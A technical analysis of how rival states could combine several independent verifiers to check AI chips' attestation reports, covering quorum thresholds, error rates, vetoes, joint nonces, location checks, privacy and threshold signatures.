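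The same calculation gives the probability of a false acceptance. Suppose a further 1,000 chips run forbidden firmware and each verifier wrongly accepts 1% of them. A bad chip passes the 3-of-5 rule only if at least three verifiers err, so its probability of passing is again 0.00000985. That probability falls to about 0.00000005 for 4-of-5 and to 0.0000000001 for 5-of-5. If the 3-of-5 rule also requires A and B to accept, the probability is 0.01² × (1 − 0.99³), or about 0.000003.

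| Rule | Wrong refusals a day | Average time between wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 102 days |
| 4 of 5 | 98 | 55 years |
| 5 of 5 | 4,901 | 27,000 years |
| 3 of 5, including A and B | 1,990 | 337 days |

The rule that includes both rivals does worse than 4-of-5 on both kinds of error. Its only advantage is that A and B can each block any chip they reject.

Mistakes become more dangerous when a verifier is captured. If A's verifier accepts all 1,000 bad chips, a bad chip passes under the 3-of-5 rule when two of the other four verifiers accept it by mistake, and about three pass every five days. If A also controls C's verifier, a single mistake by B, D or E is enough, and about 30 pass each day. Under the 4-of-5 rule, with the same two verifiers captured, about one bad chip would pass every three days.

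The higher threshold is much more vulnerable to obstruction. If B's verifier refuses every chip in A, the 4-of-5 rule requires all four others to accept. Their honest mistakes then block 3,940 of every 100,000 compliant reports, compared with 59 under the 3-of-5 rule.

The earlier conditions also cover mistakes if each verifier that errs is counted as captured. To withstand f captured verifiers and e mistakes on the same report, n must be at least 2(f + e) + 1. Five verifiers with a threshold of three can therefore withstand one captured verifier and one mistake.

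### Errors that all verifiers share

The figures above depend on the verifiers making mistakes independently, which is unrealistic because they have so much in common. If each verifier's error rate is still 1%, but a tenth of its errors come from a cause that affects all five, such as a wrong hash in the chipmaker's reference values, then all five wrongly refuse the same 0.1% of reports. At 100,000 reports a day, the shared cause alone produces 100 wrong refusals a day, whatever the threshold.

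| Rule | Wrong refusals a day, all errors independent | Wrong refusals a day, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 of 5 | 98 | 180 |
| 5 of 5 | 4,901 | 4,520 |
| 3 of 5, including A and B | 1,990 | 1,892 |

The last two rows improve slightly because the shared mistakes fall on the same chips, whereas independent mistakes would each have blocked a different chip. The 3-of-5 rule loses the most, because it now cuts a single verifier's 1,000 wrongful refusals a day about tenfold instead of about a thousandfold. Adding verifiers does not help, since a 5-of-9 rule would still wrongly refuse the same 100 chips.

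Shared errors change false acceptances even more. If they lead all five verifiers to accept 0.1% of the 1,000 bad chips, about one passes each day under every rule, including the unanimous rule, which would fail about once every 27,000 years if errors were independent.

These averages may hide long quiet periods and sudden failures. A faulty reference list could cause the verifiers to refuse all 100,000 chips on one day in every thousand, which also averages 100 a day. Operators would then lose approval everywhere at once about every three years.

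Nuclear engineering provides a rough comparison for the assumed tenth. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimated how often a shared cause disables several redundant components in US nuclear plants. Their general figures are about 2% of failure events for both members of a pair and 0.25% for all members of a group of four. The highest figure for a group of four is about 2.5%, for the screens that keep debris out of cooling water, which clog in extreme conditions.

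If a tenth of each verifier's errors were shared, then, counting in the same way, a shared cause would account for about 2.7% of the times that at least one of four verifiers erred. The assumption therefore matches the figure for the worst category of nuclear equipment. At the general figure of 0.25%, about 1% of each verifier's errors would be shared, which would still cause ten wrong refusals a day.

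Verifiers could have a larger share of failures in common than pumps and valves do, because an attacker may try to make them fail together. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce wrong refusals under the 3-of-5 rule from 101 to about 11 a day. No change of threshold could do that, so members that can afford either another verifier or separately computed reference values, but not both, should usually choose the reference values.

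### Whether the rivals need a veto

Rival states may insist on a veto despite the errors it causes. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain why in *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A flexHEG would be a secure processor attached to an AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and, in some versions, enforce rules on what the chip may run. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, which the chip would accept only if the governing states had signed them. Aarne and Petrie are therefore discussing who must approve a rule, rather than who must accept a chip's report.

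In the basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each update to the rules, so any of them can veto it. This makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. The drawback is that the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can be. A larger set of approvers also takes longer to agree, which is a problem because AI develops quickly.

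The alternative is to require k of n votes. A state without a veto would then have to worry that the others might together adopt a rule that slows a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, perhaps out of hostility or to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that would ensure neutral rules, so they expect major states to negotiate for enough votes to block a rule. They give this number as n − k, but blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. Under a 4-of-5 rule, for example, one refusal still leaves four acceptances, so blocking takes two.

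Some states might still accept a supermajority rule because it would let the other members restrain one that was becoming too powerful. This could appeal to a government that doesn't know whether it will be that member. Aarne and Petrie add that a guaranteed minimum of permitted computation would make being outvoted easier to tolerate. But they expect such a guarantee to be technically difficult at first, and doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research.

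The fear of collusion also applies to appraisal, but a veto is a poor remedy for it. Suppose B fears that the others will refuse its compliant chips to hold back its industry. The power to block acceptances would not help B get those chips accepted. B would need the power to override refusals, but then it could approve any chip it liked. A low threshold protects B better, because under the 3-of-5 rule its opponents need three refusals to block a chip. A veto would let B block A's bad chips even if C, D and E helped A pass them.

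Failing to agree also has different effects in the two settings. If approvers cannot agree on new firmware, the chips can keep the old version until it expires, and Aarne and Petrie propose a way to postpone the expiry. If verifiers fail to accept a report, a chip already working under the agreement loses its approval. Approvers also might sign an update only every few months, with time to correct a mistake, whereas verifiers judge 100,000 reports a day. If A and B must both accept, any valid report that either one wrongly rejects is refused.

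The case for a supermajority carries over better. A and B each own many chips and each want to catch the other cheating, so neither can be sure whether it will more often defend its own data centres or challenge its rival's. Both therefore have a reason to prefer a rule they could tolerate in either position.

The members could therefore use a veto for rules and a quorum for reports. Adding a firmware version to the approved list is close to the decision that Aarne and Petrie discuss, and it could require consent from both A and B. Three or four acceptances would then decide whether a particular chip matched the list. Removing a version after someone finds a security hole should take fewer votes. Otherwise, a rival that knew how to exploit the hole could keep the version approved.

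### Weighted votes and blocs

States that cannot agree on equal votes might give some verifiers more weight. Aarne and Petrie consider unequal votes for states and think some large companies might have enough bargaining power to get a vote. The quorum conditions still work if members add up weights instead of counting verifiers. *SPID-Chain* (2025), a system for confirming transactions across blockchains, uses this approach and sets a condition on the smallest total weight that two quorums can share.

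Let W be the total weight, T the weight required for acceptance and F the largest weight that captured verifiers may hold. T must be greater than F so that captured verifiers cannot force a false acceptance, and at most W − F so that they cannot block a valid one. If refusal also requires weight T, then 2T − W must be greater than F. A verifier has a veto if its weight exceeds W − T.

Suppose A and B have three votes each, E has two, and C and D have one each, for a total of ten. If acceptance requires eight votes, A and B each have a veto, because the other four verifiers have only seven votes between them. If each verifier independently makes mistakes 1% of the time, this rule would wrongly refuse about 2,010 chips a day. Lowering the threshold to seven lets the other four overrule A or B if they all agree, and reduces wrong refusals to 69 a day. A, C and E still could not pass a bad chip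 together, since they have only six votes. With a threshold of seven, no single captured verifier could pass a bad chip, block a good one or create contradictory results.

Even weighted votes may give false assurance if some verifiers tend to follow others. In the earlier conference version of *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Malkhi and Reiter deal with such dependence by listing the sets of servers an attacker might capture at the same time and designing quorums around those sets.

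In the repaired version of the five-verifier group, C depends mainly on A, and D depends mainly on B. The sets to guard against are therefore A with C, B with D, and E alone. Malkhi and Reiter's condition for signed data requires that no three such sets together include every verifier. These three sets include all five verifiers, so no quorum rule can prevent both blocking and contradictory results.

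B, D and E must be able to reach a result without A and C, in case those two obstruct, and A, C and E must be able to do so without B and D. Only E is in both groups, so if it is captured, it can sign an acceptance with one group and a refusal with the other. The members must either trust E completely or add a verifier, F, that is independent of the rest. They would then have four blocs (A and C, B and D, E, and F) and could require agreement from any three. Any two such quorums would share at least two blocs, only one of which could be captured. The six verifiers would protect against capture about as well as four independent ones.

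Blocs can also replace a veto with a rule that causes fewer wrong refusals. The members could require three acceptances, with at least one from A or C and at least one from B or D. A's bloc and E could not pass a bad chip on their own. If B made an honest mistake, D's acceptance could take its place, so independent mistakes would cause about 20 wrong refusals a day, compared with 1,990 when A and B must both accept. However, if B can dictate D's verdicts, it can still block any chip in A. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar grouping for smaller states, which could share one approver's position and so have a reason to join.

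### Different thresholds for different consequences

Approval and a finding of violation can require different numbers of verdicts. If approval takes a acceptances and a finding of violation takes r refusals, a group of n verifiers with f captured cannot produce both results when a + r − n is greater than f. With five verifiers and one captured, a + r must be at least seven, so approval could take three acceptances and a finding of violation four refusals. Two acceptances and three refusals would then lead to neither result, and the members would need a procedure for such cases.

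The secretariat could respond more mildly to fewer refusals. Two refusals might prompt it to ask the chip for a new report, which would happen wrongly about 98 times a day at the assumed 1% error rate. That is tolerable for automated requests but far too often for inspections. Independent mistakes would produce four or more refusals of a compliant chip only about once in 200 days.

This protection disappears when the verifiers share an error. A wrong reference value would immediately produce five refusals and could lead to 100 false findings of violation a day. The members should therefore require a different kind of evidence, such as an inspector's examination of the machine, before imposing a serious penalty.

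Switching a chip off calls for particular caution. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to withhold a licence. This would prevent a hostile majority from remotely disabling a rival's data centres. But A could also use it to keep non-compliant chips running, and the other members would have to respond with inspections, trade restrictions or withdrawal from the agreement. The same rule would be useless for approving reports, because A could approve its own forbidden firmware.

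## Getting the same fresh evidence to every verifier

Three acceptances count as a joint result only if the three verifiers judged the same report and the chip signed it recently. The data centre's operator controls the chip's external connection, so the operator can try to show different reports to different verifiers or pass off an old report as new. The members therefore must decide how the evidence travels, who supplies the nonce and how much each verifier may read.

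### The IETF's patterns for several verifiers

Camilo, a participant on the mailing list of the IETF's attestation working group, notes that RFC 9334 and most of the group's later work assume one verifier for each appraisal. The group has since taken up a draft, but *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns in which verifiers work together. Four people from the chip designer Arm, Huawei's French subsidiary and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT wrote it, with contributions from an Nvidia engineer. The 5 May 2026 version is a working document, not a standard, and was due to expire on 6 November unless the group renewed it. The IETF's *RATS Agenda* (2026) lists ten minutes for the draft's "future direction" at a meeting on 22 July.

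Deshpande and colleagues consider composite devices, such as a server whose processor and accelerator come from different companies. Each company may want to keep its reference values or policy private, and perhaps nobody will pay for a verifier that can appraise every part. Each verifier therefore appraises only the part it is designed for.

In the hierarchical pattern, the server sends its combined evidence to a lead verifier, either directly or through the relying party. The lead verifier checks the signature, splits the evidence into one piece per component, and sends each piece to the verifier responsible for that component. These verifiers appraise their pieces and return signed partial results. The lead verifier combines these results, may apply its own policy, and sends the outcome to the server or the relying party.

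In the cascaded pattern, verifiers form a chain, and any of them can be the first to receive the server's evidence. That verifier checks the signature, appraises the part it knows, and forwards all the evidence with its partial result to the next verifier. The last verifier combines the partial results and sends the outcome back along the chain to the first, which delivers it.

A hybrid pattern joins the two. For example, the second verifier in a chain could act as lead verifier for all those after it.

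The lead verifier, or the first one in a chain, checks on everyone's behalf that the evidence is fresh. According to IETF minutes (2025), developers were building the hierarchical pattern into Veraison by November 2025.

### Why rival states need another route

All three patterns divide the device among the verifiers, so a single verifier would decide on the accelerators, the part that matters most, without a quorum of the members.

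The members could adapt the patterns by sending all the evidence to every verifier, but trust would still be a problem. Deshpande and colleagues assume that verifiers that communicate trust each other fully. If A's verifier took the lead, it could choose which evidence the others saw and which of their verdicts it passed on. B could check the signature on an accelerator's evidence itself. But some components do not sign their own evidence, so the lead verifier signs it for them, and B would have to trust A that this evidence was genuine.

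Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure. They acknowledge that a compromised one could approve malicious devices, combine the results wrongly or leak evidence. They want its operator to harden it, store its keys securely and make its work auditable. These measures help against intruders, but not against a government that owns the lead verifier. Giving the role to E would move the problem to E, because whoever captured it could control every joint result.

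In a chain, any one verifier can block a compliant chip, although doing so should take three verifiers under a 3-of-5 rule. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that each verifier sign its own results, so B could not forge A's verdict undetected, but B could still drop or delay the evidence.

They also recommend that verifiers attest to each other before exchanging messages. B could then learn which software A's verifier runs, but not who gives its staff orders.

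The draft has critics within the IETF. Sardar (2026) argues in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that the relying party must trust each added verifier, so one broken verifier breaks the whole system. He also objects that the design exposes personal data to more parties. He voted against adopting the work in November 2025, when Zhang explained that some vendors regard their policies as intellectual property. Sardar thinks this asks users to trust vendors blindly. A mailing list participant replied that a single verifier often has complex internal parts that the relying party already trusts without seeing.

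Sardar's security objection is sound when verifiers divide the work, because a false verdict on any component then goes unchecked. It does not apply to a quorum, where the relying party only has to trust that fewer than k verifiers will falsely accept the evidence. His privacy objection is stronger for a quorum, since all five verifiers see the evidence for every component.

### Sending one report to all five

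The expired draft by Zhang and colleagues comes much closer to what the members need. Three of its authors, Zhang, Labiod and Birkholz, later worked on the newer draft, but its main procedure is missing there. That procedure has four steps:

1. The relying party sends a nonce to the attester.
2. The attester signs one piece of evidence containing the nonce and returns it to the relying party.
3. The relying party sends the same evidence to k verifiers in parallel. (Here k is simply their number, not a quorum.)
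4. Each verifier returns its verdict to the relying party, which combines them.

No verifier depends on another, so a slow or compromised one cannot hold up the rest. Zhang and colleagues want several verifiers because one could be overloaded, cut off or compromised. They also reject using one verifier as the single point of contact for the others, because its failure would make them all unavailable.

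The draft expects verifiers with the same reference values and policy to agree, but also allows for verifiers that appraise different parts of the evidence. It leaves open how to combine their verdicts and gives no details of the reputation system it suggests for verifiers. Its security section contains only a note that the text is still to come. The draft therefore specifies how evidence reaches the verifiers, but not what happens if a party along the way cheats.

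In the example, the secretariat would be the relying party. Each day it would receive 100,000 reports and send out 500,000 copies. It could instead let the operators send their reports straight to the five verifiers, so that it would not have to hold the evidence. It would then need another way to make sure that all five received the same report. For instance, the operator could send the secretariat a hash of the report, and each verifier could include in its verdict the hash of the report it had appraised.

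### Hiding the refusals

Zhang and colleagues describe selective presentation, a form of cheating that is possible when there are several verifiers. In the passport model, the attester delivers the verdicts, so it can forward one verifier's acceptance and withhold another's refusal.

A quorum rule reduces the damage, because the operator still needs three acceptances and hiding two refusals doesn't add any. However, the secretariat would not learn that the verifiers disagreed, so the hidden refusals could not trigger a new report or an inspection under any rule that provides for one.

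Hiding refusals also lets the operator keep trying. Suppose a chip runs forbidden firmware, and each of five verifiers has a 1% chance of accepting any given report from it through a random mistake. If the operator submits 100 fresh reports to all five, each verifier has a 63% chance of accepting at least one, and the operator has a 74% chance of getting acceptances from at least three verifiers. If all three acceptances must concern the same report, that chance falls to about 0.1%. The secretariat should therefore count verdicts together only if they contain the same evidence hash. Repetition would help the operator less if the mistake came from an error in a verifier's code, because the error would usually recur on every attempt.

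The secretariat can stop the remaining attempts by collecting the verdicts itself, as in the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, so that each refusal reaches it directly. But they point out that a relying party could itself switch between verifiers that disagree, and so influence the outcome by choosing which ones to ask. The members would have to require the secretariat to ask all five verifiers every time, and let them check that it did.

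Another remedy is to log every verdict before the operator receives it. Each verifier would enter its verdict in a log from which nobody can delete anything. The secretariat would reject any verdict missing from the log and look up the other verdicts on the same report. The operator could still deliver acceptances itself, but it could no longer hide a refusal.

The log helps only if everyone sees the same entries, since whoever runs it might otherwise show the secretariat a version without the refusals. It also cannot contain a verdict from a verifier that never received the evidence. An operator that expected B to refuse could avoid sending B the evidence, so the secretariat needs to know which reports are due each day and treat each missing verdict as unresolved.

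### Who supplies the nonce

A nonce has to come from outside the chip. Sardar criticises an IETF standard for saying only that it usually comes from outside. If the operator's equipment can choose the nonce, the operator can have the chip sign a report today, while it runs approved firmware, and use that report next month.

In the simplest arrangement, each verifier sends every chip its own nonce, so the verifier knows the report it receives is new without trusting anyone else. But if each chip signs a separate report for each nonce, 100,000 chips must sign 500,000 reports a day. Zhang and colleagues say separate reports could be prohibitive in data centres where hundreds of verifiers might check one device.

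Separate reports also make disagreements harder to interpret. If A accepts a chip at noon and B refuses it at one o'clock, they may have judged the same facts differently, or the operator may have changed the firmware in between.

Zhang and colleagues have the relying party issue a single nonce so that all five verifiers judge the same report and the chip signs only once. But all the verifiers then depend on the relying party for freshness. If an employee of the secretariat gave A next week's nonces, A's chips could sign that week's reports in advance while running approved firmware, then switch to forbidden firmware. Every report would contain the expected nonce, so all five verifiers would accept it. A higher quorum would not help, because this is a common-cause failure.

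The verifiers can remove this dependence by creating a nonce together. Neither IETF draft describes such a procedure, but cryptographers have long used a method called commit and reveal, which would work as follows:

1. Each verifier chooses a long random number, keeps it secret and publishes its hash. The hash commits the verifier to the number without disclosing it.
2. Once all five hashes are public, each verifier reveals its number, and the others check it against the hash.
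3. Everyone hashes the five numbers together in an agreed order. The result is the joint nonce.

B knows that nobody outside its verifier had its number before the reveal, so nobody could have computed the joint nonce earlier, even if the other four verifiers and the operator were working together. Each of the five has the same assurance, and the chip still signs only one report.

Much of this protection comes from the hash in the last step rather than from the commitments. If the verifiers added their numbers instead, the last to publish could choose a number that produced any total, including a nonce from an old report. With a hash, it can only guess, which is hopeless for a 256-bit nonce. But if chips accepted only 64 bits, an operator with a million stored reports could match one of them in about 18 trillion guesses, which would take half an hour at ten billion hashes a second. The commitments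 also prevent this, because each verifier has to fix its number before it sees the others.

Commitments matter more if the members also use the joint value to pick chips at random for an extra challenge. They might want these surprise checks because a fresh report shows only the chip's state when it signed. Suppose they draw 1,000 of the 100,000 chips every hour, and 100 chips in A run forbidden firmware. The draw misses all 100 about 37% of the time. Without commitments, A could wait for the others' numbers and then try numbers of its own until the draw missed all 100, which would take about three attempts on average.

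### When a verifier refuses to reveal

Even with commitments, the last verifier to reveal its number can work out the result before the others do, and can withhold its number if it dislikes the result.

The others should not start again, because A could then block every round. They can instead compute the nonce from the remaining four numbers. Reports signed with this nonce are still fresh as long as at least one of the four verifiers kept its number secret until the reveal. A loses its own assurance, but only because it withheld its number.

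If the lottery leaves out A's number when A refuses to reveal it, A can choose between two draws, one with its number and one without. The chance that at least one draw misses all of A's bad chips is 60%, compared with 37% for a single draw. If C's verifier cooperated and the two revealed last, they could choose among four draws, and the chance would rise to 84%. But everyone would see the refusals, and A could not plausibly blame a technical fault every hour.

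The members can remove this choice by having each verifier split its number into five shares beforehand and give one to each verifier. Any three shares can recover the number, so the others can complete the round without A. They need a way to check in advance that the shares are valid. Three verifiers acting together could recover everyone's number early and predict the nonce, but this adds little risk under a 3-of-5 rule because three captured verifiers can already pass any chip.

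All chips can share one joint nonce, because each report also contains the chip's own identity. Five commitments and five numbers would then be enough for 100,000 reports. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea for parties that already trust each other. A service called an Epoch Bell sends out a value marking the start of a new period, and many devices can include that value in their evidence. Five states could use commit and reveal to run such a bell together.

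A shared nonce needs a deadline. If the nonce stayed valid all day, a chip could sign just after midnight, switch firmware and submit its report in the evening. The deadline must also allow for delays. Birkholz and colleagues note that the nonce reaches different recipients at different times, and evidence sent through a relying party takes longer to arrive.

### Genuine evidence from another machine

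A nonce prevents what Sardar calls a replay attack, in which an operator reuses old evidence. He distinguishes this from a relay attack, in which a machine passes its challenge to a genuine device and presents that device's answer as its own. Researchers found a vulnerability to relay attacks in production software and reported it with a severity rating of 7.5 out of 10.

In the example, each report contains the chip's public key, so a compliant chip cannot stand in for another chip on the inspectors' register. But the report does not show that the chip is inside the machine that delivered it.

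Sardar proposes including in the evidence a value derived from the encrypted connection between the two parties, so that evidence from one connection is useless on another. This is harder when five verifiers share a report, because each has a separate connection. If the operator's server contacted every verifier directly, the chip could sign a hash of all five connection values. If the report went through the secretariat, only the secretariat could check the connection, and the verifiers would have to trust its result.

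### Location needs separate measurements

An operator might also relay answers to disguise where a chip is. The delay-based method limits how far away the chip can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the method uses "landmark servers" at known places to challenge the chip and time its signed reply.

All five verifiers can appraise the same firmware report because the chip's signature covers the firmware hashes. When the chip replies to a landmark, however, it signs the challenge but not the delay, which only the landmark's clock measures. If A's landmark timed a reply at 40 milliseconds, A could report 4 milliseconds and forward the chip's genuine signature, and B could not tell. B therefore has to trust A for any delay that A forwards, and if all five verifiers accept A's measurement, they all rely on a single source.

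Landmarks can't use the joint nonce either. A distant chip could sign it as soon as it became public and send the reply to an accomplice next to the landmark, who would answer almost instantly. Each landmark has to choose its own challenge and keep it secret until sending it.

So each verifier needs measurements from landmarks it trusts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that covering the world's major data centres would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. One network would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and five times as much if every verifier built its own. The members would need fewer servers if the agreement covered fewer sites. Renting servers from Google, as a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 did, would be cheaper, but if all five verifiers did so, they would again share a source of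 error.

B would do better to place a landmark just across the border from A than inside A, where A might open it, alter its clock or read its challenges in advance. A could still slow the signals down, which might lead B to refuse a compliant chip, but it could not speed them up, so B can rely on a quick reply without trusting A's network.

A quick reply places the chip within a circle around the landmark. B should calculate the radius from the speed of light rather than the lower speed in fibre, since an operator could use radio links. The circle may include parts of several countries. With landmarks in two places, B knows the chip is where the circles overlap, which may exclude the forbidden countries.

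Standards for reporting location would not remove the need for separate measurements. At the IETF's November 2025 meeting, Michael Richardson and Ramki Krishnan presented a format for location results that the relying party could use without knowing how the verifier had produced them. Henk Birkholz asked how long such a statement would stay valid and where the claim came from. The second question is crucial for rival states. Each verifier could issue a verdict based on its own landmarks, and the secretariat could then apply the quorum rule to those verdicts.

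### What the reports reveal to a rival

B's verifier would see every report from A's data centres. B could use the serial numbers to identify A's dealers from sales records and to track chips between sites. Firmware versions would show which machines still had known security holes, and B's intelligence agencies might be tempted to exploit those holes. B could also work out from the number of reports alone how large A's fleet was, how fast it was growing and when part of it was out of service.

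Deshpande and colleagues recommend that verifiers request, and attesters produce, only the evidence the policy requires. They also argue that using several verifiers can improve privacy if none of them sees all the evidence. Members that duplicate the appraisal lose this advantage because each sees everything, so they have more reason to keep the evidence to a minimum.

An operator cannot delete the serial number from a signed report, because the signature would no longer match. The chip would have to leave the number out, or sign a separate hash of each claim, computed with a random number so that nobody could guess the claim from its hash. With separate hashes, the operator could reveal some claims and withhold the rest. It would still have to reveal the firmware hash, because every verifier compares that hash with the reference values, and this would show them the firmware version. A zero-knowledge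 proof could in principle show that the hash is on the approved list without showing which entry it matches, but every verifier would then need a correct program for checking such proofs.

The operator can encrypt the report once and then encrypt the decryption key separately for each of the five verifiers, so that the secretariat and the network companies cannot read the evidence in transit. Deshpande and colleagues recommend restricting sensitive evidence to the intended verifier in this way. But B is an intended verifier, so encryption cannot hide any evidence that B needs for its appraisal from B.

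Confidential joint computation can hide individual reports from the verifiers when they only need a total. A draft from the Crypto Forum research group, listed by Potaroo (2026), describes a family of methods called Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions. Say the members want to know how many chips still run an old firmware version. Each chip's answer is 1 or 0. The operator splits it into random-looking numbers that add up to the answer and gives one to each server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and adding the servers' sums gives the total. No server sees an individual answer as long as at least one server follows the protocol.

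The servers can also detect invalid answers, such as a chip counted as 50, but not a false 0 from a chip that should have answered 1. The method would therefore suit statistics about the fleet but could not replace appraising signed evidence. The verifiers could instead appraise the evidence inside a sealed machine that released only their verdicts. They would all have to trust that machine, and if they ran one shared program on it, they would lose the benefit of writing separate code.

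Chips could also hide their identities. An Internet draft by Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, listed in Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, covers Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. Complete anonymity would be a mistake here, because one compliant chip could then report in place of ten others. Sardar also warns that evidence without a unique hardware identifier lets an attacker who holds any one machine's key divert connections to that machine.

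A pseudonym that changes daily would be a compromise, provided that each chip can have only one at a time. The verifiers could count each chip once and match their verdicts on it, but could not follow it over several weeks. If they rejected a report, the operator or the body that issued the chip's credential would have to tell the inspectors which chip had sent it.

With pseudonyms, the secretariat could also mix the reports from all members before forwarding them. B would then see 100,000 reports a day without knowing how many came from A, unless A used chips or firmware that nobody else had. Mixing would also make it harder for B to obstruct A. B could learn from its operators which pseudonyms were its own and refuse all the others, but it would then be refusing chips in C and D too. Location verdicts would have to stay separate, since a verifier that measures where a chip is can usually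 tell whose it is.

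## Combining the verdicts into one checkable result

The secretariat may hold five signed verdicts on a report from different verifiers. It needs to combine them into one result that an outsider can check without trusting the secretariat. It can attach the separate signatures as a list, or the verifiers can jointly produce a single threshold signature. With either method, the verdicts must first be comparable.

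### What each verifier signs

RFC 9334 describes the role of a verdict but leaves its format open. To count verdicts together, the secretariat needs at least six fields in each:

- The evidence hash shows which report the verifier judged.
- The nonce ties the verdict to the current round of reports.
- The device identifier names the chip, by a hash of its public key or by that day's pseudonym.
- The policy version shows which rules and reference values the verifier applied.
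- The outcome is an acceptance or a refusal.
- The expiry is the time after which nobody should rely on the verdict.

The evidence already contains the nonce and the device key, but a secretariat that never handles the evidence needs to see them in the verdict. With 32-byte hashes, the six fields take about 140 bytes. The verifier must sign all six together. If the signature did not cover the expiry, for example, an operator could replace it with a later one.

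The policy version is easy to overlook. Suppose version 7 of the policy checks only a chip's firmware, and version 8, which took effect this morning, also requires debugging mode to be off. A chip in A runs approved firmware with debugging mode on. C and D have not installed version 8, so they correctly accept the chip under version 7. A's captured verifier falsely accepts it under version 8, while B and E reject it.

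If the secretariat counted only outcomes, it would find three acceptances and pass the chip. But the acceptances from A and C don't show that the two agree, because C never checked the debugging mode. If the secretariat counts only verdicts under version 8, it has one acceptance and two refusals, and it must ask C and D to appraise the report again.

The field should contain a hash of the policy text and the list of approved firmware, rather than just a version number, because two verifiers could hold different files that are both labelled "version 8". Verifiers that write their own code can still share this hash, because it covers the rules and not the program that applies them.

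Verdicts may also expire at different times. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a joint result should lapse when fewer than three acceptances remain valid. If four acceptances expire at 18:00, 20:00, 22:00 and midnight, the joint result lasts until 20:00.

### A list of separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the flexHEG series, give a short program for counting signatures. They wrote it for firmware updates, which a flexHEG processor should install only if k of n parties have approved them. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

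1. The processor computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the next signature on the list and skips it if the named signer is not authorised.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from that signer.
4. Otherwise, it checks the signature against the firmware hash and the signer's public key, and adds the signer to the count if the signature is valid.
5. It approves the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the list runs out first, it rejects the update.

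Suppose k is three and the list contains two valid signatures from A, one from an unknown party, a forged one in B's name, and then valid ones from B and D. The processor counts A once, skips A's second signature and the unknown party's, and rejects the forgery. It then counts B and D and approves the update. The forgery does not prevent B's valid signature from counting, because the processor records a signer only after finding a valid signature.

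The program needs some changes before it can count verdicts. A party signs a firmware update only if it approves, but a verifier also signs refusals, so the program must read each verdict's outcome. It must also compare the verdict's other fields with the report and check that the verdict has not expired. The secretariat should read the whole list instead of stopping at the third acceptance, because it needs to know about refusals.

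The members should also check that no public key appears twice on the list of authorised signers. Algorithm 1 detects duplicates by the signer's name, so the owner of a key listed under two names could vote twice.

### How a threshold signature works

With a threshold signature, the verifiers hold shares of one private key, and a quorum of them can sign without reassembling the key. The outsider checks one ordinary signature with one public key.

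The shares come from a method called Shamir secret sharing, which relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Let the private key be 42, and hide it in the formula f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x². The coefficients 5 and 3 are random, and f(0) is the key. Each verifier receives the value of f at its own number:

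| Verifier | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42 + 5 + 3 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 42 + 10 + 12 | 64 |
| C | 3 | 42 + 15 + 27 | 84 |
| D | 4 | 42 + 20 + 48 = 110 | 13 |
| E | 5 | 42 + 25 + 75 = 142 | 45 |

Any three verifiers can recover the key by multiplying each of their shares by a coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients depend only on which three take part. For A, B and C they are 3, −3 and 1, which gives 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. For C, D and E they are 10, −15 and 6, which gives 840 − 195 + 270 = 915, and dividing 915 by 97 leaves a remainder of 42.

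Two verifiers learn nothing about the key. A and B can work out that the key equals C's share minus 42, but C's share could be any number from 0 to 96, so the key could also be any of those numbers. Real schemes replace 97 with a prime of about 76 digits, so nobody can find the key by trying every value.

### Signing with FROST

Verifiers that really did recover the key would give it to whichever of them did the sum. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, avoid this. Their specification, RFC 9591, comes from a research group associated with the IETF and is not itself a standard. A coordinator, which could be the secretariat, runs two rounds:

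1. Each participating verifier picks two random secrets for one-time use and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full set of commitments. Each participant combines its one-time secrets, its key share and a hash of this material into a signature share, and returns it.

The coordinator adds the signature shares together and checks the total against the group's public key.

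The addition works because a Schnorr signature, the type that FROST produces, has the form z = r + c × s. Here s is the private key, r is a one-time secret and c is a number derived by hashing the message with other public values. Say c is 10, and A, B and C contribute 20, 31 and 8 to r, which makes it 59. Still modulo 97, their signature shares are:

- A: 20 + 10 × 3 × 50 = 1,520, which leaves 65
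- B: 31 − 10 × 3 × 64 = −1,889, which leaves 51
- C: 8 + 10 × 1 × 84 = 848, which leaves 72

These add up to 188, which leaves a remainder of 91 when divided by 97. A single signer who knew the key, 42, would get 59 + 10 × 42 = 479, which also leaves 91. The three verifiers have produced the same signature without any of them seeing the key.

In the full protocol, each verifier's contribution to r combines its two one-time secrets in a way that depends on the message and on everyone's commitments. This prevents forgeries that were possible in earlier schemes. A verifier must delete the secrets after use, because reusing them can reveal its key share.

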